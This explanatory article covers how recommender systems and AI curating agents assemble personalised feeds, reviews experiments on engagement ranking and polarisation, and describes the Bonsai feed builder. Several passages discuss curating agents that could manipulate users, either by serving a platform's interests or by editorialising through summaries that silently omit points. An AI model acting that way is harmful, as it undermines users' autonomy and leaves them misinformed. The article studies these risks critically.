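# Personalised feeds assembled by AI agents: manipulation risks, defences and user autonomy

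## How feeds are chosen, and what an agent changes

A personalised feed is a stream of posts, videos or articles that software selects and orders for one person. Examples include TikTok's For You page and the home screens of Instagram, YouTube and X. This software is called a recommender system. Most recommender systems use records of past behaviour to estimate how likely a person is to click on a post, like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching, and they put the posts with the highest estimates near the top. This method, called engagement ranking, suits companies that depend on advertising revenue.

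Since about 2025, another kind of software, the curating agent, has begun to take over part of the work of choosing feeds. A curating agent is built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and uses tools such as a web browser to find, select, order or summarise content for a person over several steps. People can tell an agent in plain sentences what they want to read about, but they also come to depend on its account of material they have not read themselves. Researchers study how both kinds of software can manipulate their users, and what might help users notice or prevent it.

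### How much of a feed software now chooses

Facebook and Instagram once showed people mainly what their friends had posted. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends, according to company data cited in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). In that opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) claim that Meta, which owns both platforms, had monopolised "personal social networking". Most of the time once spent on friends' content now goes to short videos by strangers, which an algorithm recommends. Friends' original posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's main feed and 5% of Instagram's, although one exhibit gave 25% for Facebook, possibly because it included posts that friends had reshared.

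Meta had a reason to want these numbers low, since its defence was that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's viewing time, but the judge accepted them. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case. The figures cover only friends in both the judge's opinion and the passage of Meta's brief quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Presses Judge To Toss Monopoly Charges*, although the Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) applies them to friends and followed accounts together. Time spent on other followed accounts, such as those of newspapers or musicians, is presumably additional.

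### Three stages

No system can examine every post on a large network each time somebody opens the app, so recommenders work in stages. They first use quick, rough methods to cut a pool that may run to billions of posts down to a few hundred candidates, drawn from accounts the person follows and from posts like those they have engaged with before. A slower, more careful model then scores each candidate. Finally, a step called re-ranking adjusts the results for variety, so that one prolific author or one subject does not fill the screen. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, describe this sequence as typical of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a primer by academics and people from the industry, count four stages because they start with moderation, which removes posts that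 break a platform's rules.

Users of the big platforms rarely see how their feeds are chosen. MySky, which has more than 60,000 daily users, is a feed for the social network Bluesky, and its settings panel lays out the stages in order. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) explains that one group of sliders sets how much of the feed comes from followed accounts, from posts those accounts liked, from familiar authors and topics, and from whatever is popular. Raising one lowers the others. The next group sets how much a post's constructiveness and its likely engagement each count. The panel ends with penalties for repeated authors and topics.

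### The scoring rule

The scoring stage does most to decide what a person sees, and the usual rule for it is short:

value of a post = the sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The probabilities come from machine learning. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains that the software predicts a person's reaction to a post from the way like-minded people reacted to comparable ones. He estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predictions are weak for any one person. On most platforms, he wrote in 2023, users engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the rate was only a little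 over 5%. The systems are much better at finding what will catch on with a large group or a small niche.

By contrast, somebody at the company picks the weights. An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a platform counts three actions, giving a like a weight of 1, a reply 10, and a tap on "show less" −20. Post A is local news and Post B is a political insult.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Probability of "show less" | Score |
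|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (local news) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Post B (political insult) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

Post A, the local news, gains 0.10 from likes and 0.10 from replies and loses 0.02, for a score of 0.18. Post B, the insult, gains 0.04 and 0.50 and loses 0.20, for a score of 0.34. The insult ranks higher, even though people are less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to ask for less of it. If the weight of a reply falls from 10 to 1, with the predictions about the user unchanged, Post A scores 0.09 and Post B scores −0.11, so the local news ranks higher. With these numbers, the insult ranks higher only when a reply counts for more than six likes. Whether it should is a value judgement that behavioural data cannot settle, particularly as the formula treats grateful and furious replies the same.

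Facebook has been through a real version of this. In 2018 it introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from brands and media. Narayanan pieced the formula together from the company's descriptions and from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. It was a weighted sum of predicted interactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster, and a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Facebook found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this rewarded divisive posts in turn, since those reliably draw comments, but he says that nobody outside can be sure without more internal documents. (What engagement ranking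 does to the people who use it is a separate question, on which there are by now large experiments.)

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan pointed out that Twitter had to publish the weights separately because it changed them too often to keep them in the code. He approved of the heavy weight on negative feedback. He was also glad that the formula seemed to ignore dwelling (pausing over a post while scrolling), because people pause over many things they would never choose to see.

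X, formerly Twitter, released new code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The description accompanying the May version gives the same weighted sum over 15 actions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting, and the system also marks down authors who appear repeatedly (X, 2026). Dwelling on a post is now among the predicted actions, but the description omits the values of the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much it counts.

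X also says there that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and relies on a neural network to judge relevance. That claim is about the network's predictions, which X then combines in a weighted sum. Some systems have a network produce the final score, with no fixed weights. Even then, as Moehring and colleagues explain, the platform must first label past behaviour for the network to learn from, and the labels assign a value to each like, follow or post. The platform still makes a value judgement, but earlier in the process, where it is harder to spot.

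### What an agent adds

A curating agent also has to collect, judge and order material, but it can use different resources.

An AI agent that uses a language model can judge a post directly from its words and images, whereas a conventional recommender learns what a post is like largely from who engaged with it. This is a difference of degree, because platforms have long run classifiers over posts to catch spam or hate speech. But a company fixes a classifier's categories in advance, while a language model can apply a criterion the user has just thought up, such as including council planning decisions but leaving out gossip about who might resign.

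That depends on the agent taking instructions in words, which is probably the larger change. Engagement ranking uses revealed preferences, meaning what a person's behaviour suggests they want, whereas instructions express stated preferences, meaning what the person says they want. The two often differ. Lazar and colleagues give the example of people who deplore how heated online argument is but keep engaging with posts that provoke outrage. A system that records only engagement cannot detect their regret. Users can tell an agent about it, and the agent can save what they say in a user model, a store of known and inferred information about a person's interests, values and circumstances. Lazar and colleagues want users to be able to inspect and correct that store, which is hardly possible with the long strings of numbers that represent a person in a conventional recommender.

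An agent can also search several services, whereas a platform's recommender draws on what that platform holds. Someone who uses X to find new AI papers could instead have an agent check preprint servers, university repositories and specialist forums, and return a single digest. The agent could likewise gather friends' posts from Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon.

An agent can also rewrite what it finds. A recommender normally passes on a post as its author wrote it, so its influence lies in selection and order. An agent may instead condense twenty articles into three sentences. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, warn that agents that browse for people will control how information is presented as well as which information arrives, and that this editorialising could reshape beliefs and desires over time. Readers can still find a low-ranked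 post if they scroll far enough, but a summary gives them no sign of the points it leaves out.

A recommender can use a language model without being an agent. X adapted its ranking model from Grok, the chatbot model of its sister company xAI, but the ranking model outputs engagement probabilities. Lazar and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of system by whether the language model has executive control. In an LM-assisted recommender, the model classifies or scores posts inside an otherwise ordinary pipeline. In an LM-agent recommender, it decides when to search, which tools to call and when to revise its picture of the user.

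### Three arrangements

There are three arrangements, which differ in what the software lets a user do and in who controls the software itself.

The most familiar arrangement is a platform's recommender with written controls. The company still runs the same pipeline, but users can name or pick subjects they want to see more or less of. Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, lets people choose topics based on their activity in the app. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, reported that it reached the main feed in June 2026. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, judged that the company's further experiments still left out some of users' biggest requests. Where such controls exist, only a small minority of users touch them, according to Lazar and colleagues. Houghton (2026), in *Forget 'Subscribe'*, advises musicians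 to teach their fans to use the new controls on Instagram, Threads and TikTok to boost the musicians' reach, so a preference that a user states may have been suggested by someone else.

A platform agent is a curating agent that a platform company controls and shapes to serve its own interests. Kapoor and colleagues, who coined the term, describe it as a go-between that, like a matchmaker, deals with both sides and may take a cut. They expect platform agents to be the default because platform companies already have the users, the data and the money invested in models. Their definition includes companies that aspire to become platforms, and they give OpenAI and xAI as examples.

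A user-side agent is controlled by the user and answers only to them. Kapoor and colleagues call it an "agent advocate" and compare it to a lawyer, who represents one party. It might run on the user's computer or on an encrypted private cloud, where the platform can't access it. The user is then also the operator, meaning the person or company that runs an agent and sets its instructions. With a platform agent, the operator and the user are different parties with different interests.

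Real products do not always fit one category. MySky is a recommender with extensive controls, but its makers, not Bluesky, run it. An agent on someone's own laptop may send every request to a model that a large AI company trained and can change, so calling it an agent does not establish how far the user alone controls it.

### Manipulation and autonomy

Writers in this field often leave "manipulation" and "autonomy" vague. Lazar and colleagues describe manipulation as communicative strategies that "compromise agency", and attentional agency as the deliberate allocation of attention in response to reasons. These descriptions suggest two working definitions. Manipulation is influence on what a person attends to, believes or wants that works by bypassing or weakening their capacity to judge for themselves. Autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their own attention, and to form their own beliefs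 and aims, for reasons they would accept on reflection. Philosophers disagree about what else autonomy requires, and some of their disagreements matter a good deal for AI agents.

Under these definitions, manipulation can occur without anyone intending it. A ranking formula that responds to signs of a person's irritation can be manipulative even if every engineer involved meant well. An agent that shows its user a strong argument and the evidence for it is not manipulating them, however much their opinion changes. People can also be autonomous without doing all the sorting themselves. Lazar and colleagues object to chronological feeds that show only subscriptions because these feeds require too much deliberate attention and become unmanageable as a person's network grows.

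The insult in Post B is a harder case. Some people who reply to it want the fight and would still say so the next morning, while others reply on reflex and wish they had never seen it. The formula gives both groups the same score, and the platform cannot tell from replies alone which group it is serving.

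## What engagement-ranked feeds do to the people who use them

Researchers can ask people which posts they wanted to see, which a ranking formula cannot do. Since 2023, several teams have used browser extensions to record or rearrange people's feeds on Twitter (now X), Facebook and Reddit, and have surveyed the same people about what they saw and thought. Their results show how far engagement ranking departs from what people say they want and how much it changes what they believe and feel, which gives a baseline for judging agents.

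### What people click on and what they ask for

Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two versions of each participant's Twitter feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement ranking would have shown each user. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed, as a chronological feed would have shown them. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

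The chronological feed serves as a baseline because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry feed is partly the result of that choice, and many earlier studies could not separate it from the effect of ranking. On YouTube, for example, researchers found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, after long suspecting that the site's recommendations led them there.

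Ranking made the feed angrier. In the preprint of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give plain percentages: 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38%. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations and better about their own side by 0.08. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely answers spread around their average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect.)

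People didn't especially want these tweets. Across all topics, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political choices lower, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site when the feed is ranked, so for political content, their behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences. The researchers had also expected the ranked feed to improve readers' mood, reasoning that a company trying to keep its users would favour things they enjoy. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

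Tweets from the other political side made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological one. This did not support the popular complaint that the algorithm seals people in a bubble of agreement.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so that person had judged. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before, and the two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell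 sharply and the tilt towards the reader's own side disappeared.

This result is a warning for any system that gives people what they ask for, including AI agents that curate feeds, but the test was limited. It drew on only twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

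Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, had people read what the system recommended. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to, then trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one recommendation, based on their predicted actual preferences, based on their predicted ideal preferences, or chosen at random. The ideal version was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual version was more likely to suggest a story about a salacious paternity scandal.

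Where the two predictions differed, 52% of people chose to read the article matched to their actual preferences and 40% chose the one matched to their ideals. People also enjoyed the articles matched to their actual preferences more, by half a point on a seven-point scale. But the recommendations matched to their ideals left them feeling better off (3.9 against 3.2) and more inclined to say they had spent their time well. They also said they would pay more for that service and were more inclined to use it again.

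Economists have tended to trust behaviour over survey answers, which may predict behaviour badly or reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. Some of this may apply here, since few people will say in a survey that an article on saving money did them no good. But the experiment also doesn't show that people's ideals are their real preferences and their clicks only a weakness, because they enjoyed the paternity scandal more. A reasonable person might want some of both kinds of article, and a formula that learns only from clicks can't determine how much of each.

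Asking people about one post at a time does not capture how they judge a whole feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults who put together news feeds, participants considered the feed as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives.

Platforms already use some stated preferences, from surveys and "show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven big platforms agreed that many companies use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that this can help keep users. But few people fill in surveys, so rankings still depend mostly on engagement data such as clicks, which every user produces. Companies that sell advertising also have reason to be wary of changes that might shorten visits.

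### The part played by replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values people hold with the values expressed in their feeds. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, and installed an extension that recorded their feeds. The researchers trained a language model on human judgements to label the values that each post expressed. They could then compare three rankings of the values: how much a person cared about each, how often it appeared in posts from accounts they followed, and how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing it.

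People follow accounts that share their values. The average correlation between a person's values and those in the available posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, where 1 means the values are ranked in the same order and −1 means the reverse. The correlation between their values and those in the posts the algorithm promoted from that pool was −0.15. The algorithm promoted posts about conformity, security and tradition and demoted posts about caring for others. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

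Replies may explain why a system that learns from people's behaviour would promote what they care about less. Likes and reposts in the data mostly went to posts in line with people's values, but the correlation between replies and people's values was slightly negative for Democrats (−0.07) and barely positive for Republicans (0.06), presumably because people often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in the formula Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

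Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which users argue with posts that offend them and the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts to argue with. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up more than nine-tenths of engagement, and users tended to give them to content they agreed with. The loop arises only if the algorithm gives heavy weight to replies, which are rare.

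The evidence for the loop itself is thin. The study recorded 961 actions on posts by 149 people, and 6.8% of those actions, or about 65, were replies. The study was also observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested experimentally.

After the paper came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported part of its account. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a reaction, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of the same. His post, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), also said that X had boosted the predictor fifteenfold for friends' posts in the previous month, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the 2024 data describe a formula that X has since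 changed.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

A feed that people would not have chosen does not necessarily change their opinions. To test whether X's feed does, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the study could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

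Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all these attitudes shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, as Democrats' views hardly moved. Neither party loyalty nor affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other, changed measurably in any group.

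Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated effect on the same index was only 0.02 SD, and a lack of data does not explain this, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other (3,759 against 1,206).

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who leaves the algorithm still follows those accounts, so much of what it introduced stays in the feed.

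The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out another. People who had actively chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users, for instance in how much they want to control what they read, and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers also relied on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned setting.

Still, the asymmetry helps explain a set of experiments that had seemed to show that the algorithms did not affect political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Others removed reshared posts, showed less from politically like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. The changes altered what people saw, and the chronological feed also reduced the time they spent on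 the platforms, but none had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. All of the participants had already used the platforms' algorithms. If the algorithm's influence lasts through the accounts people follow, removing it for a few months may not reverse the effects of years of use.

### Changing particular kinds of post

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. It may remove some hostile posts and add others, so the effects could cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) focused on one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked each political post in a person's X feed for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party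 lines, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and the changes to the feed began on the fourth day. One group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its comparison group, because an extension pushed them far down the feed. Another group saw 23% more than its own comparison group. Afterwards, people rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.1 points warmer, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. In surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by roughly four or five points on a similar scale, but these effects had faded by the end. About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their feeds, so they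 probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Curiously, removing nearly all of the hostile posts had no more effect than adding a few. However, the margins of error are wide and both results are barely statistically significant, so the comparison is weak evidence. The study also included only people who regularly saw political posts, and it took place at a tense point in an election year.

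*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger test of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Outside researchers designed three of the rankings for a competition, and the team picked the other two.

One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position. A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news stories on subjects the person followed, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

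Across the 9,386 people in the analysis, the five rankings together lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings for the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. The estimate for each ranking was a reduction, but only two were statistically significant on their own, the ranking that pushed down insults (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). Trust in other people generally rose a little. Well-being, empathy across party lines and support for political violence didn't change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even for people who got extra news.

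The effects on the platforms were just as slight. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Their reports of good experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, about as much as their goodwill rose. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests this was because the team had no chance to refine the rankings with users, or because news about the other side is a bit depressing. (The feed builder MySky grew out of this project.) Stray also mentions that surveys inside the feed found no effect, whereas in Piccardi's experiment they had found the larger effects.

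### Why the results differ, and how small they are

| Platform and period | What changed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order, or less of certain kinds of content | Up to three months for the chronological feed | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Ten days | Other party 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder |
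| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five rankings that favour constructive posts or news | Six months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |

The experiments contradict each other less than their headlines make it seem. No experiment that only switched people between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changed affective polarisation. The two teams that did change it had directly altered the proportion of hostile or constructive posts. The Meta experiment on like-minded sources instead changed whose posts people saw, and a post from the other side can be either friendly or contemptuous. In Milli's data, engagement ranking showed people more tweets from the other side, but also more hostility.

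Results also depend on the outcome measured and the platform. Feelings about the parties are deep-rooted and hard to shift in seven weeks. Views on a current court case or a foreign war are probably easier to change, and those are the views that shifted on X in 2023. X is also unusually political, and its algorithm at the time favoured conservative posts in the feeds of both Democrats and Republicans. An algorithm that boosted both sides equally might produce no average shift.

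An effect of 0.027 SD is tiny. If scores on the index follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For the 0.12 SD shift in opinions on X, the corresponding figure is about 53%.

Researchers often compare such effects with the historical trend. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so 1.5 points equals two and a half years of that rise. The comparison is fair, but it makes the effect sound larger than it is, partly because the annual rise is small. Stray and colleagues also describe their result as similar to Piccardi's 2.1 points, but Piccardi's figure measures only warmth towards the other party, while Stray's measures the gap between warmth towards one's own party and towards the other.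 One-off exercises designed to reduce hostility, such as a conversation or a video, shift the thermometer by 5.4 points on average. Their effects tend to wear off, though, while an altered ranking can stay in place.

These experiments may understate what ranking does. The extensions worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The experiments also changed only the participants' own feeds, so their friends went on posting as before. A 2018 experiment that took people off Facebook altogether did reduce polarisation, which fits the idea that the accounts people follow keep influencing them under any ranking.

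Sceptics think the platforms get too much of the blame. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, list three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are largely responsible when they do, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation. The newer experiments don't refute the sceptics on polarisation, since an effect of a point or two on a hundred-point scale is compatible with most of America's polarisation having other causes. The newer evidence on algorithms supports the sceptics less, because Gauthier's results imply that some of the accounts users seem to have chosen freely were first recommended to them.

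### Accuracy of beliefs

Feeds might also leave people knowing less. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) tested this on a miniature platform. In spring 2023, about 500 Americans voted up or down on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts that could be checked within weeks, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. People upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with them and 24% of those that did not, and they were more likely to vote, up or down, on the more toxic posts.

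A second group of 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers varied how they chose the posts. Some people got a random selection, and others got engagement ranking, which selected the posts with the most votes of any kind. In the personalised version, liberals and conservatives each saw the posts their own camp had upvoted most. "Bridging" ranking favoured posts that both camps had upvoted about equally. "Intelligence-based" ranking was meant to turn up inconvenient facts by selecting posts that a reader's own camp had passed over and the other camp had liked.

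In the full version of the study, presented at the CHI conference (2026), personalised engagement ranking left people more polarised and less accurate in their beliefs than any other method tested, although they thought well of the posts. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, an account of the work from the lead author's university, the University of Copenhagen, reports that users also rated these feeds as more insightful. If that holds outside the laboratory, users' satisfaction with a feed is poor evidence that they are well informed.

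The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that bridging and intelligence-based ranking did better on only some topics, and that neither was best in every case. Three forecasts are too few to say much about accuracy in general, and reading three posts about the stock market is very different from using TikTok. The researchers also compared thousands of overlapping groups assembled by computer from the same participants. They therefore avoided the usual significance tests, so their results describe this sample and give little idea of what another sample would show.

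"Engagement" has an odd meaning in this experiment, too. Participants had to vote, and the instructions defined an upvote as agreeing with a post, thinking more people should see it, or both. Such a vote is closer to a stated preference than to an angry reply or a pause while scrolling. The harm therefore came from showing people what their own side approved of, much as Milli's stated-preference feed had removed the other side's posts. A curating agent that faithfully collects what its user and like-minded people endorse could have the same effect.

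### What people choose to post

Every experiment so far takes the available posts as given and measures what happens when some people see a different selection. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that much of the harm may come from how ranking changes what people post. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, people who post learn which messages spread, and over time the supply of information changes for everybody, including those whose own opinions no feed has changed. On this view, feeds can seriously damage the supply of information even if their effects on individual readers are weak.

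The rewards are large. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, the average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, against 2,800 in the chronological one. News organisations had less than half as much presence in the algorithmic feed, while political activists had about a quarter more. An editor or campaigner who saw this would have reason to adapt. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of the psychology, explains that people repeat whatever the algorithm rewards because they want attention and status. The review also uses the history of Facebook's formula to show how little control engineers have over the outcome once users start to respond. The 2018 version, which the company meant to favour friends and family, fits that description.

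The size of this effect is unknown. An experiment on a few thousand users cannot measure it, because those users are too small a part of any writer's audience to change what the writer does. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or a self-contained community and track what people posted over the following months. Stray and colleagues expect that constructive ranking across a whole platform would push journalists and politicians towards more constructive posts, and would reduce polarisation by more than their experiment did. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, though, since people who post for attention may learn to imitate constructiveness as readily as they learned to provoke.

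The supply problem also affects the baseline in these studies. If people have learned from years of engagement ranking to write angrier posts, the chronological feed contains those posts too, so comparing the two feeds misses that part of the harm. Milli and colleagues make this point about their own results. A curating agent has the same supply problem, because it can ignore a platform's ranking but must still choose from posts that people wrote with that ranking in mind.

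## Turning a person's own words into a feed

On several services, people who dislike what engagement ranking selects can now describe in a sentence what they want instead. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives a useful test case: "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos".

A friend would understand this request at once, but software has to resolve several ambiguities. "Keep" applies to a source, while "fewer" applies to a subject and a format, so the two instructions conflict whenever the newspaper posts a video of a flood. Some people would want that video because they trust the paper and object only to strangers' footage. Others are losing sleep over the news and want neither the paper's videos nor strangers'. "Fewer" is vague too. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, points out that showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding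 it until further notice are different requests. It is also unclear what should replace the videos.

### Bonsai: four steps from sentence to ranking

Bluesky lets outside developers supply feeds to its users, which has made it the main testing ground for feeds built from written requests. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues made a feed builder for Bluesky at Princeton, and *Bonsai* (2025) documents every step.

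In the planning step, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the person's description and proposes where to look and what to include or limit. It can draw on a database of 1,277 existing feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs" (ready-made sets of accounts). The user can then edit everything. Bonsai has no data on where accounts are based, so someone who wants a local newspaper would do best to name it. One participant who asked for more people in their area got a feed full of strangers.

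In the planning step, the user must also choose one of two labels, "shown less often" or "never be shown", for each thing they want to limit.

Next, in the sourcing step, Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from the past 96 hours from each source, and checks for new ones every half hour. In the curating step, the language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's preferences. Strongly preferred material gets 8 to 10, preferred material 5 to 7, and anything the user didn't mention 3 or 4. Posts to show less often get 1 or 2, and posts never to show get 0, which removes them.

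Finally, the ranking step orders the posts by relevance, recency and popularity. Bonsai ranks them separately on each measure, then combines the three rankings with weights that depend on the setting the user picked, such as "Focused", "Fresh" or "Trending".

This last step can undo part of the request. A disaster video marked "shown less often" stays in the pool with a relevance score of 1 or 2. Because it is probably new and widely shared, a setting that favours fresh or popular posts could still rank it above the newspaper's report on the school budget. Bonsai measures popularity by other people's engagement, counting a repost as three likes and a reply as two. Choosing "never be shown" removes the video, but may also remove the newspaper's own flood coverage.

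Fifteen Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included an instruction to filter something out. Seven annotators then compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant or better and 16% irrelevant, and said that 7% should have been excluded. They could rate a post relevant because it matched the written instructions, even if it didn't interest the user who wrote them.

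Participants liked that Bonsai let them choose sources and subjects separately. One followed researchers who also post about politics, and had muted 30 keywords without getting rid of the political posts. With Bonsai, this person could see the research posts without the political ones. Another enjoyed liking and replying to posts without worrying about how this would affect what the algorithm showed them.

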